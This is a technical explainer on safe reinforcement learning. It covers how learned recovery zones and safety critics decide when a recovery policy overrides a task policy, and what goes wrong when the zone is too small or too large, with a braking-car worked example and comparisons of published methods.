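# What Goes Wrong When a Learned Recovery Zone Is Too Small or Too Large

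## How a learned recovery zone decides which policy acts

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, an agent (such as a robot arm or a simulated car) observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward over time. Early policies are close to random. Their mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but on hardware one bad action can break the robot or whatever is next to it. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore define constraint violations, which are events the agent must avoid both during and after training, such as collisions, falls or toppled objects.

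Some systems use two policies. The task policy chooses actions to earn reward and is not designed to ensure safety. When a safety violation looks likely, the recovery policy replaces the task policy's action and steers back towards safe states. The situations in which the recovery policy acts make up the recovery zone, and in many recent systems a neural network learns from data when to switch. The recovery policy may take over after recovery has become impossible if the zone is too small, or so early that the task policy hardly acts if the zone is too large.

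Dividing control between two policies is an older idea than the learned recovery zone. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work that learned a "safety function" to rate states and a "backup policy" to bring a plant back from a critical state. It also describes a robotics method in which a "reset policy" took over once its value function fell below a threshold. Recovery RL is the design that later work most often builds on or disputes.

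### Recovery RL, step by step

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tested their algorithm on six simulated domains and a surgical research robot. In the simplest domains, a point has to cross a plane to a goal without touching an obstacle. In Object Extraction, a harder domain, a gripper has to lift a red block from among its neighbours, and a violation occurs when any block tilts by 15 degrees or more. Every violation ends the episode.

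Training starts with offline data, before the agent acts. The algorithm needs recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and a flag for violations. Some transitions must contain violations, but none has to show the task being completed. For the navigation domains, the researchers placed the agent at random and drove it at the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added noise to the controls once it was close, which made toppling likely. They used 8,000 transitions for the simplest domain, 455 of them with violating states, and 20,000 for Object Extraction, only 363 of them with violating states. In Object Extraction, the algorithm did much worse when the researchers skipped offline training, but 1,000 transitions were enough for good results.

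**The safety critic.** From these records the algorithm fits a safety critic, a network that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of the discounted probability of a future violation. The critic comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who used it to reject risky actions and to constrain the training of a single policy. Write cₜ = 1 if the state at time t is a violation and cₜ = 0 otherwise, and let γ, the risk discount, be a number between 0 and 1. The critic's target is then

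Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + …]

where E is the average over what may happen if the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ and then goes on following its policy. Since an episode stops at its first violation, at most one term in the sum differs from zero. A violation that is certain to happen k steps ahead gives the value γᵏ. With γ = 1 the sum is simply the probability that a violation ever happens.

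Nobody can observe an endless future, so the network learns from single steps, using a Bellman equation, which expresses the value at one step through the value at the next:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ · E[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

The value is 1 if the current state is a violation, and otherwise γ times the expected value one step later. For each recorded transition, training moves the network's output towards a target computed from this rule with a slowly changing copy of the same network. High values therefore spread backwards from a recorded violation, first to the last state and action before it, then to the pair before that.

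The equation doesn't specify which policy's future the critic predicts. In Recovery RL, the critic predicts the future of the composite policy, in which the task policy acts outside the zone and the recovery policy acts inside it. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose this because the task policy never runs unfiltered. Srinivasan and colleagues had already given a reason for a similar choice. If the data come partly from a random early policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless actions followed it. A critic that predicts the future of an already constrained policy is less prone to this error.

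The recovery policy chooses actions only to lower the critic's value. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two versions. The model-free version is a network that outputs the action with the lowest predicted risk. The model-based version learns how the environment responds to actions, simulates several candidate plans and picks the one with the lowest summed risk. Both depend on the critic, so the same network determines when the recovery policy acts and guides which actions it chooses.

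**The threshold and the zone.** The designer picks a risk threshold ε between 0 and 1, and the recovery zone follows:

recovery zone = {(s, a) : Q(s, a) > ε}

The settings γ and ε together determine how far from danger the zone reaches. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned them for each domain, ending with γ between 0.5 and 0.85 and ε between 0.05 and 0.35. The zone consists of state-action pairs, so when a gripper is close to a block, moving towards the block may fall inside the zone while moving away falls outside. Thananjeyan and colleagues also considered a simpler critic that rated states alone, but it could trigger recovery only after the agent had reached an unsafe state. With pairs, the algorithm can replace the action that would have taken the agent there.

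**Choosing the action.** Each time step then runs as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic scores that action in the current state.
3. If the score is at most ε, the agent executes the proposal. If the score is higher, the agent executes the recovery policy's action instead.
4. The algorithm records what happened and updates the critic and both policies.

The rule does not depend on earlier steps. The task policy proposes a new action at each step, and it regains control as soon as a proposed action scores ε or less.

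**Online updates.** The updates in the last step move the zone while the agent learns. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the agent executed, but the task policy's training records list the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy overruled it. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) extended the method to environments whose dynamics change. They expect the critic to start out pessimistic, because their offline data consist largely of violations, and to become less so as ordinary task behaviour enters its data. They consider the early pessimism useful because it prevents violations while the task policy is at its worst. In Object Extraction, switching off the online updates did far less harm than leaving out the pretraining.

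Thananjeyan and colleagues compared algorithms by the ratio of task successes to violations. They report that Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better on this measure than the next best method in the simulated domains and 3 times better on the robot, where each algorithm had only three runs.

Later systems keep the threshold test but change other parts of the method. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) applies it to simulated driving but lets episodes continue after a violation, because early stopping kept the agents from learning to drive well. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) predicts future violations with a learned model of the environment and compares this approach with Recovery RL's simpler critic. *SEVI* (2026) also switches to the recovery policy when the critic's estimate is too uncertain, regardless of the predicted risk.

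### The recoverable set

A threshold on the critic determines where the recovery policy acts, but not whether it succeeds there. A recovery policy's recoverable set is the set of states from which it avoids a violation with a stated probability.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, spell out a strict version. Let the learned policy take one action, and let the backup policy act from then on. The starting state is recoverable if the system stays within its safety limits throughout and, within a fixed number of steps, reaches a region where the backup policy can hold it indefinitely. Disturbances and sensor noise make the outcome uncertain, so Goodall and Belardinelli ask only that this happen with a probability of at least 1 − ε. (That ε is a tolerance on an undiscounted probability. Recovery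 RL's ε is a threshold on a discounted one, and the two numbers are not interchangeable.)

Before Recovery RL, researchers had already used such a definition to write down the ideal switching rule. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) lets the learned policy act only if its action leads to a recoverable state, and otherwise uses the backup policy. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a check works. A simulator predicts the next state, runs the backup policy from there for a fixed number of steps, and tests whether it reaches a safe resting point. This requires a reliable model of the environment. Recovery RL uses the critic's estimate instead of such a model, which is why its zone can be wrong.

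The recoverable set belongs to one particular recovery policy. Two policies on the same robot in the same room have different recoverable sets if one is more skilled, and a policy's set changes as it learns. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the states from which a learned policy stays safe when a car must brake before an obstacle. This feasible region was larger after 10,000 training steps than after 50. They distinguish it from the maximum feasible region, which contains every state that at least one possible policy could keep safe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, draw the same distinction using probabilities, with the safe set of any one policy lying inside the safe set of the best available policy.

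A state can be recoverable in principle but not by the installed recovery policy. The boundary should be based on the states from which the installed policy can recover, because that policy will have to act.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli also object to how Recovery RL draws its zone. Recovery RL's critic estimates risk under the composite policy, and they argue that the resulting safe region may be smaller than the largest achievable one, so that the recovery policy intervenes unnecessarily. Their own method scores a proposed action by assuming that the backup policy acts from the next step onwards, which matches the definition of recoverability more closely. The mismatch in Recovery RL can also make the safe region too large. If the task policy avoids an obstacle by itself, the composite policy's risk is low, even if the recovery policy would fail from the same state.

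### A worked example: the braking car

A robot that has to brake to a stop is a common example in this literature, and *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses it to explain what "recoverable" means. In a simple version, a car drives along a straight road toward a fixed obstacle. The task policy is designed to make progress, and the recovery policy only brakes, at the car's maximum of 5 m/s². The car cannot steer, nothing unexpected happens on the road, and touching the obstacle violates the constraint.

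At 10 m/s the car needs 2 seconds to stop. Its average speed over those seconds is 5 m/s, so it covers 10 m. In general, a car at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of

d = v² / (2b)

which here is v²/10.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m |

The recoverable set consists of all combinations of distance and speed in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/10. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance the recovery policy needs, so the correct boundary of the recovery zone is a curve in the plane of distance and speed. Yang and colleagues derive the same formula for their car, which brakes twice as hard and so needs 5 m at 10 m/s. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) finds a similar curve by simulating full braking from a dense grid of starting distances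 and speeds.

Since the zone consists of pairs, the proposed action matters as well. Suppose the policies choose a new action every 0.1 seconds and the task policy proposes to hold 10 m/s for one more step. The car will travel 1 m before the recovery policy can brake, so the proposal is acceptable only if at least 11 m remain. With shorter control steps, the extra distance approaches zero, and 10 m can serve as the boundary at this speed.

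The figures also depend on the recovery policy, as they should. A policy that had only learned to brake at 2.5 m/s² would need 20 m to stop from the same speed, so the correct zone would be different even with the same car and road.

### What "too small" and "too large" mean

At each time step, the task policy proposes an action. The state-action pair may or may not lie in the recovery zone, and the action may or may not leave the system in the recoverable set. If the current state is recoverable, this gives four cases.

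| | The proposed action keeps recovery possible | The proposed action leads out of the recoverable set |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the zone, so the task policy acts | Correct | Missed takeover |
| Inside the zone, so the recovery policy acts | Needless takeover | Correct |

A recovery zone is too small if it leaves out at least one action that leads out of the recoverable set. The rule permits that action, and a missed takeover occurs when the task policy chooses it. Often nothing visibly goes wrong at that moment. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car following another much too fast. The cars will not touch at the next time step, so a one-step check detects no problem, but the brakes are too weak to prevent a later collision.

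A recovery zone is too large if it includes actions after which recovery would still be easy. When the task policy proposes one of these actions, the recovery policy takes over needlessly. By the strict definition, a takeover is needless even if the proposed action would have left the recovery policy with a centimetre to spare, but few engineers would object to a margin that small around an estimate that is bound to be somewhat off. The margin becomes a problem when it includes large regions where the recovery policy would have coped easily. How much margin is too much depends on how bad a violation is compared with lost progress on the task, so it is partly a matter of choice. Whether a takeover was missed is less a matter of choice, at least once the required probability of recovery is fixed.

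A zone can be too small in some places and too large in others. In an invented but plausible version of the block task, the recorded violations cluster around the red block because the researchers added noise to the controls there. A critic that learned from these records might give a high score to harmless nudges near the red block and a low score to a sweep that knocks over a block elsewhere, which the records rarely include. The zone would then be too large near the red block and too small elsewhere. A lower ε would enlarge the zone everywhere, which might catch the dangerous sweep but would also block more of the harmless nudges. The total size of a zone is therefore a poor measure of its quality, since two zones can cover the same number of pairs but differ on the ones that matter.

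Papers are also easy to misread when compared, because many describe the region left to the task policy instead of the recovery zone. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walking robots with a "safe region" that contains every state within a set distance of upright standing. The main policy acts inside that region and the recovery policy acts outside it. The designers set the distance by hand and let it grow during training, so that the recovery policy acts less and less. A larger safe region therefore means a smaller recovery zone, and a safe region that is too large risks missed takeovers. The same term can also have opposite meanings in different papers. *RECREG*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, uses "recovery zones" as another name for its probabilistic safe sets, in which the task policy keeps control, whereas in Recovery RL the task policy loses control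 in the corresponding set. Readers therefore need to know which policy acts inside a region before they can interpret a claim that it is too big.

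## What sets the size of the zone, and where errors enter

Unsuitable values of the risk discount γ and the risk threshold ε make the recovery zone too small even if the safety critic makes no mistakes. Errors in a real critic also move the zone's boundary, either inward or outward.

### The lookahead in γ and ε

Since a violation that is certain to happen k steps ahead scores γᵏ, it triggers a takeover only if γᵏ > ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln γ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

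k < ln ε / ln γ

The lookahead is the largest whole number k that satisfies this condition. If a violation is certain but further away than the lookahead, its score is ε or less, so the task policy stays in control.

In Navigation 1, the simplest of Recovery RL's domains, γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.3. The limit is 5.4, so the lookahead is 5 steps (0.8⁵ is 0.33, which is above ε, and 0.8⁶ is 0.26, which is below it). The same calculation gives lookaheads of 2 to 8 steps across all the values that Thananjeyan and colleagues published.

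| Domain | Recovery policy | γ | ε | Lookahead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | both versions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | both versions | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Maze | both versions | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Object Extraction | model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Object Extraction | model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 |
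| Image Maze | model-free | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Image Maze | model-based | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Surgical robot | model-free | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned these values by experiment rather than deriving them from how long a recovery takes. In Maze, the model-based recovery policy plans 15 steps ahead but takes over at most 2 steps before a violation that is certain to happen.

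The lookahead is even shorter when a violation is uncertain. A violation that happens k steps ahead with probability p contributes pγᵏ to the critic's value. Under the Navigation 1 settings, an action with a one-in-three chance of causing a violation at the next step scores 0.27 if it carries no other risk, so the task policy may execute it.

Whether 5 steps are enough depends on how long the recovery takes. In Navigation 1 and 2, an action moves the point directly, without momentum, so the point can turn away almost at once. But the braking car, travelling at 10 m/s with a new action every 0.1 seconds, needs 20 steps and 10 m to stop. Under the Navigation 1 settings, the recovery policy takes over only when the collision is at most 5 steps away. The car is then no more than 5 m from the obstacle, so even though the critic has predicted the collision correctly and the car brakes fully, it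 hits at 7 m/s or more.

To brake in time, the recovery policy would have to step in when the task policy proposes an action that leaves slightly less than 10 m. After that action the car would brake for almost 20 steps before touching the obstacle, so the violation is 21 steps ahead. For such an action to trigger a takeover, γ would have to be about 0.945 with ε at 0.3, or ε would have to be about 0.009 with γ at 0.8. In the second case, the network would have to reliably distinguish 0.009 from zero.

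### What happens when γ rises or ε falls

A higher γ lengthens the lookahead but makes the critic's values harder to tell apart. Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped the pretrained critic's predicted risk in the navigation domains, for several values of γ and for moves in each of the four main directions. With a higher γ, the predicted risk rose more gradually towards an obstacle, so the critic could flag danger earlier. When γ was too high, the predicted risk spread across so much of the map that safe and unsafe states were hard to distinguish.

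A likely reason is that no competent policy exists during pretraining. A poor policy eventually collides from most starting points, and a γ close to 1 barely discounts a collision far in the future. Small errors in the critic also matter more when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a critic that underestimates the risk by 0.05 delays the takeover by about 40 steps. Under the Navigation 1 settings, the same error delays it by less than one step.

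The driving benchmark *SafeRL-Kit* used this pair, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, which gives a lookahead of 229 steps. In one of its tasks, a simulated car earns reward for progress but must stay below a speed limit. Recovery RL broke the limit on an average of 187 steps per episode, out of at most 500. Three methods that train a single policy under a safety constraint broke it on 5 to 8 steps. *SafeRL-Kit* says the main cause is probably estimation error in the critic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the long lookahead, because *SafeRL-Kit* also left out the offline pretraining that Recovery RL depends on.

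Changes to ε seem to matter less. Thananjeyan and colleagues varied ε in Object Extraction with γ fixed, and counted successes and violations at the end of training, averaged over 10 runs. Violations stayed relatively low and task performance stayed good over a range of thresholds. Competing methods were more sensitive to their own main setting, the weight on the safety penalty.

The lookahead formula suggests why. Halving ε adds ln 2 / |ln γ| steps to the lookahead, which is 1 step at γ = 0.5, about 4 at γ = 0.85 and about 69 at γ = 0.99. The test covered only one domain and the model-based recovery policy, so it doesn't show that the choice of ε is harmless at the long lookaheads that a car or a walking robot might need.

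### Why an exact critic leaves no margin

A longer lookahead would let the car brake in time, but only just. Recovery RL's critic predicts the future of the composite policy, including the rescue, so the zone has no safety margin if the environment has no randomness, the critic is exact, and the lookahead covers the whole recovery.

Suppose the current state is recoverable and the task policy proposes an action that leads to another recoverable state. From there the recovery policy can still prevent a violation, and under the composite policy it will take over when it has to. No violation follows, so the critic's value is 0 and the task policy keeps control, however little room remains. The value rises above 0 only when the task policy proposes an action after which the recovery policy would fail. At that point the recovery policy takes over, in the last state from which it can succeed. (If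 the task policy would have avoided the violation by itself, the value stays at 0 even beyond that point.)

For the car, let γ be 0.95 and ε be 0.3. At 11 m or more from the obstacle, holding 10 m/s for one more step leaves at least 10 m, so the critic's value is 0. Just below 11 m, the value jumps to 0.95²¹, or 0.34, which is above ε, so the recovery policy takes over. Since the car covers 1 m per step, the takeover happens between 11 m and 10 m, and the car stops with less than 1 m to spare. If its brakes have become 10% weaker since training, it needs 11.1 m to stop and always hits the obstacle.

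Lowering ε does not help, because the critic has no values between 0 and 0.34 here, so every threshold in that range gives the same boundary. A critic that scores only the recovery policy would give the same boundary, since it also returns 0 wherever that policy still works.

If the road is sometimes slippery, the probability of a collision rises gradually as the car gets closer, so a lower ε does trigger the takeover earlier. But the resulting margin covers only the randomness that the critic has learned about, not errors in the critic itself.

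Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that shows how such errors use up a margin. Their system screens the actions of a policy whose parameters no longer change. Each unsafe event has a cost, each episode has a cost budget, and the margin is the remaining budget minus the predicted future cost of an action. In simplified form, the bound is

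next margin ≥ current margin − critic error − L × prediction error

The critic error is the amount by which the critic's value falls short of the cost just incurred plus the lowest cost predicted from the next state. The prediction error is the distance between a learned model's predicted next state and the actual one. L measures how steeply the critic's value can change between neighbouring states. When the current margin is zero, any error of either kind may make the next margin negative. Kwon and colleagues note that the bound does not certify that a whole run is safe.

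### Where the estimation errors come from

A critic learns about danger from recorded violations, which are scarce. In Object Extraction, only 363 transitions, less than 2% of the offline data, had violating states. Thananjeyan and colleagues updated the critic on batches of 1,000 transitions, so an early batch would have contained about 18 transitions with violating states. Such transitions were more common in the navigation data, making up 10% for Navigation 2 and 17% for Image Maze. As in the invented block example, the zone tends to be too small where a kind of violation is missing from the records and too large around the recorded violations.

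*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first of these errors. It compares critics' predictions with the true costs in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. An ordinary safety critic underestimated the extent of the hazards, so a recovery zone based on it would have been too small around them.

Function approximation adds errors even where data are plentiful. At the edge of the recoverable set, the exact value can jump between neighbouring states, as it does from 0 to 0.34 for the car. A neural network tends to fit a smooth slope instead. States just inside the recoverable set then score too high, which enlarges the zone, and states just outside score too low, which shrinks it. The first effect gives the zone a small, unplanned margin.

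The critic also bootstraps, meaning that its training targets contain its own estimates. An error therefore passes back to earlier states, multiplied by γ at each step. If every update adds the same error e, the total approaches e/(1 − γ), which is 5e at γ = 0.8 but 100e at γ = 0.99. This is another reason to distrust a very long lookahead.

These errors can have either sign, but the recovery policy's choices bias them downwards. Among actions with the same true risk, the policy usually picks the one whose risk the critic underestimates most. That low estimate then enters the target for the previous step, and the zone shrinks. Recovery RL's equation also limits how far the values can rise. *SafeRL-Kit* let episodes continue past a violation but kept the factor (1 − cₜ) in that equation, because the factor caps the critic's value and curbs overestimation.

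Partial observation also causes errors. If the sensors miss something that matters, different situations can look identical, and the critic can only return their average. For example, a still image may show an obstacle but not its direction of movement. If the proposed action leads to a collision at the next step in 30% of such cases, the critic's value under the Navigation 1 settings is 0.24, so the task policy always keeps control, even when a collision follows. If the share were 50%, the value would be 0.4 and the recovery policy would always take over, needlessly in half the cases. Since most situations that look alike are harmless, the zone is probably more often too small than too large.

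Recovery RL's results with camera images are consistent with this. On the surgical robot, the algorithm received images of only 48 by 64 pixels, and the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic was the bottleneck. The violation labels could also be wrong, because a neural network inferred contact with obstacles from the robot's readings. A missed contact trains the critic to rate a dangerous action as safe, and a false alarm trains it to rate a safe action as dangerous. With three runs and 6,000 offline transitions, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the images from that of noisy labels or scarce data.

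Distribution shift can cause errors even in critics that were accurate on their training data. It occurs when the robot moves to a new place, its hardware wears, or its task policy improves and begins to visit states that earlier policies never reached. Training does not constrain the critic's output in such states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) examines safety filters that rely on a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. These filters can miss new hazards and even fail to prevent known ones, because they confidently classify unfamiliar risky situations as safe. In a recovery system, that error would make the zone too small where the agent has the least experience. Kwon and colleagues cite policies for simulated diabetes control that were trained to satisfy a safety constraint but violated it on patients not included in training.

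### Deliberate pessimism

Most of these errors can shrink the zone, and a missed takeover usually does more harm than a needless one. Many researchers therefore bias the critic upwards.

The simplest method is to train several critics and use the highest estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this with two copies of Recovery RL's safety critic, so the recovery policy takes over if either copy scores the action above ε. If each copy independently missed 10% of the dangerous actions, both would miss only 1%. But the copies are not independent, because they learn from the same records, and neither has information about violations missing from those records. A second copy therefore helps more with unstable training than with gaps in the data.

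Kwon and colleagues also take the maximum over several critics. Their main version uses it to make risky actions less likely rather than to block them, because a hard cut-off is sensitive to errors in the critic. They tested the full system on five benchmarks with conditions that differed from training. After a short adaptation period, it earned more reward than a strong baseline in four, and its average cost was equal or lower in all five. These results don't show how much the maximum contributed. Kwon and colleagues list excessive pessimism as a limitation, since it can steer the policy away from useful actions.

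Disagreement between critics is an imperfect guide to danger. *BCPPO* (2026) trains an ensemble of critics with different starting parameters and random selections of the data, and attributes their disagreement to limited data or unstable training. Neither proves that an action is unsafe, so using the highest estimate, or switching to the recovery policy whenever the critics disagree, will cause some needless takeovers in unfamiliar but harmless places. Disagreement also fails to capture the randomness of the environment, since all the critics may agree that an action leads to a violation half the time.

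#### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the pessimism into training. Their critic minimises the usual Bellman error plus an extra term:

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions)

Minimising this term lowers the predicted risk of recorded actions and raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose. The two effects largely cancel where the policy mostly repeats recorded actions, but where it chooses new ones, their predicted risk rises by an amount controlled by the weight α.

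This system has no recovery policy, so when an action scores above the threshold, the agent samples another from the same policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, it executes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The threshold changes during training. It equals (1 − γ) times the difference between the permitted failure probability, χ, and the average number of failures per episode in the previous round, so it becomes stricter after a round with more failures.

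Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γA/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the average overestimate that the extra term produces, δ is the limit on how much the policy may change in one update, and A measures how strongly the new policy's choices can change the risk. Only Δ lowers the bound, so pessimism has to compensate for both the sampling error and the change in policy. In the worst case, A is 2. Because the critic's values cannot exceed 1, Δ can then outweigh the last term at γ = 0.99 only if δ is below about 0.00005. The bound is therefore more useful for showing the direction of pessimism's effect than for predicting a failure rate.

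The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that must not fall. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. One of those methods, which used an ensemble of critics to estimate uncertainty, also reached almost no failures, but later in training.

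Failures still occurred even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set χ to 0. They attribute this mainly to the critic's approximation errors early in training, before it has learned to recognize failure. Average failures dropped below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. Stricter settings of χ reduced failures further but slowed task learning.

A critic of this kind could give a recovery system the margin that an exact critic lacks, because it can raise the value of a recoverable state from 0 to above ε. However, the margin would be widest where the policy departs from the records, which may not be where recovery is hardest. A car might get almost no margin when driving fast on a well-recorded stretch of road, and far more than it needs when driving slowly on an unrecorded one.

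#### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues object that the conservative critic raises its estimates too widely. In their CarGoal2 maps, it predicted high costs across the whole area and blurred the outlines of the real hazards. Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, varies how pessimistic it is for each transition. For each recorded transition, they calculate how much the critic's parameters would shift if that transition changed slightly. A large shift indicates that the critic has little other evidence, so they give the pessimistic term more weight. They double the weight if the predicted cost is also above average.

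This alone would leave poorly covered regions with inflated costs indefinitely. The algorithm therefore also finds the most uncertain transitions, estimates their costs from the nearest transitions where the critic's uncertainty is low, and moves the critic a limited distance towards those estimates. This assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar costs, which is doubtful where costs change abruptly, such as at the car's last chance to brake.

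Bethell and colleagues compared the three critics on six simulated tasks. In CarButton1, a car must press the right button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. The permitted cost in both tasks below is 5 per episode.

| Measure | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the slope of predicted costs, CarGoal2 | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Average cost in training, CarGoal2 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
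| Average cost in training, CarButton1 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| Success rate after training, CarButton1 | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Average cost after training, CarButton1 | 0 | 7.9 | 15.9 |

The clearest gain is in the shape of the cost map, where the error was 83% lower than the ordinary critic's. A steeper and better-placed slope would make a recovery zone's boundary less sensitive to the exact choice of ε. The safety results are weaker. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations, but their reduction of nearly 40% for CarButton1 is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism. Both older critics had slightly lower training costs than the new critic in that task. In CarGoal2, the new critic had the lowest cost of the three, but the margin was much smaller than the variation between runs.

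After training on CarButton1, the car with the ordinary critic incurred no cost but completed only half of its 10 runs. With the Uncertain Safety Critic, it completed all 10, at three times the permitted cost. These results show a trade-off between safety and task completion, but they don't directly measure missed or needless takeovers, because neither the conservative critic nor the Uncertain Safety Critic was used to switch between two policies in these experiments.

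## When the zone is too small: takeover after recovery is impossible

Suppose the braking car's critic learned from records of a car with better brakes, which slowed at 8 m/s². From 10 m/s that car needed 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 m to stop, so the critic rates holding speed as safe until the obstacle is 6.25 m away. The recovery policy then takes over and brakes as hard as the present car can, at 5 m/s². The speed v at impact follows from

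v² = 10² − 2 × 5 × 6.25 = 37.5

so the car hits the obstacle at about 6.1 m/s. The recovery policy braked perfectly, but it needed to start 3.75 m earlier.

More generally, if the critic's boundary is right for a deceleration of B but the car can brake only at b, a car travelling at speed v hits at v√(1 − b/B). The share of speed left at impact depends only on b/B. Here that share is 61%, so with the same critic, a car travelling at 20 m/s would hit at 12.2 m/s. Even if the critic overestimates the brakes by only 10%, the car still hits at 30% of its initial speed.

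| Distance at takeover, from 10 m/s | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 |
| 9.5 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 8 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 6.25 m | 6.1 m/s |
| 5 m | 7.1 m/s |
| No takeover | 10 m/s |

The first half metre of delay adds 2.2 m/s to the impact speed, and the next 1.5 m adds another 2.2 m/s. Late braking still helps, since a car that hits at 6.1 m/s has lost almost two thirds of its kinetic energy. But every row below the first counts as one collision. The experiments in this section count falls, unsafe events or failed episodes, so they don't show how much harm a late takeover still prevents.

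### Takeovers that never happen and takeovers that come too late

In the example, the recovery policy takes over too late. In other cases it never takes over, and the task policy is still in control when the violation happens. The two cases call for different repairs. If the critic's score rises too slowly, a longer lookahead or a lower threshold may trigger the takeover earlier. No practical threshold will help if the score stays near zero because the records contain no such violation or the sensors don't detect the danger.

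A log of which policy was acting only partly distinguishes a late takeover from a failure of the recovery policy. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues found the recovery policy inactive during every violation, so the takeover clearly never came in time. When the recovery policy is active during a violation, it may have started too late, or it may have failed from a state it should have handled.

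*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) pairs a policy that explores by pursuing goals with a pretrained safety policy. In a simulated task with a pole balanced on a cart, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control. The researchers conclude that the switch came too late, but they also suspect that the safety policy had had little training in those states. With one pretrained safety policy the agent made no mistakes in three runs, and with the worst it made more than 25, so the quality of the pretraining mattered. The researchers could have changed the thresholds to switch earlier, but they preferred not to because the agent would have explored less.

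Distinguishing a late takeover from a weak recovery requires finding the last state from which recovery was possible. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) does something close to this for OpenVLA, a model that chooses a robot's actions from a camera image and a written instruction. The researchers trained a predictor to raise an alarm before a failure. They then restored simulator states saved up to 40 steps before or after each alarm, and did the same around sudden rises in the predicted chance of failure. From each state, they ran the model four more times with some randomness in its actions. They estimated recoverability as the share of these runs that succeeded, and placed the "point of no return" after the last recoverable state. They judged early warnings using only the frames before that point.

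The method takes many runs and gives rough estimates. The researchers ran 3,509 continuations for 51 failed episodes, but could use only 25 of those episodes for the early-warning test. In the others, they found no clear point of no return, or it came so late that a continuation might have failed by running out of time. With four runs from each state, a state with a true success rate of one in four fails every run 32% of the time. The test also measures whether the same model can still complete its task. To measure late takeover in a two-policy system, one would restore the states in the same way, let the recovery policy act, and count how often it avoids a violation.

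### SafeExplorer: shrinking a hand-designed zone

In SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues varied the size of the recovery zone directly. Their task policy learns to walk or run with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the recovery policy, they trained a neural network beforehand to stabilise the robot from randomised poses, then froze it. The recovery policy takes over when the robot's distance from its upright pose, calculated from the height and tilt of its body, exceeds a set radius. This radius normally grows at a steady rate during training, which shrinks the recovery zone.

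The main experiments used three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and the Unitree Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. Compared with PPO alone, SafeExplorer reduced falls during training by factors of about 255, 43 and 21, respectively. These factors exclude falls that occurred while training the recovery policy. Counting all of those falls against a single training run lowers the factors to 21, 2 and 2.8.

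The trigger is a formula, so these experiments test the zone's size and shape, not the errors of a learned critic. This is true even of the comparison method that Daneshmand and colleagues call Recovery RL, because they replaced its critic with the same formula.

#### The Walker2D series

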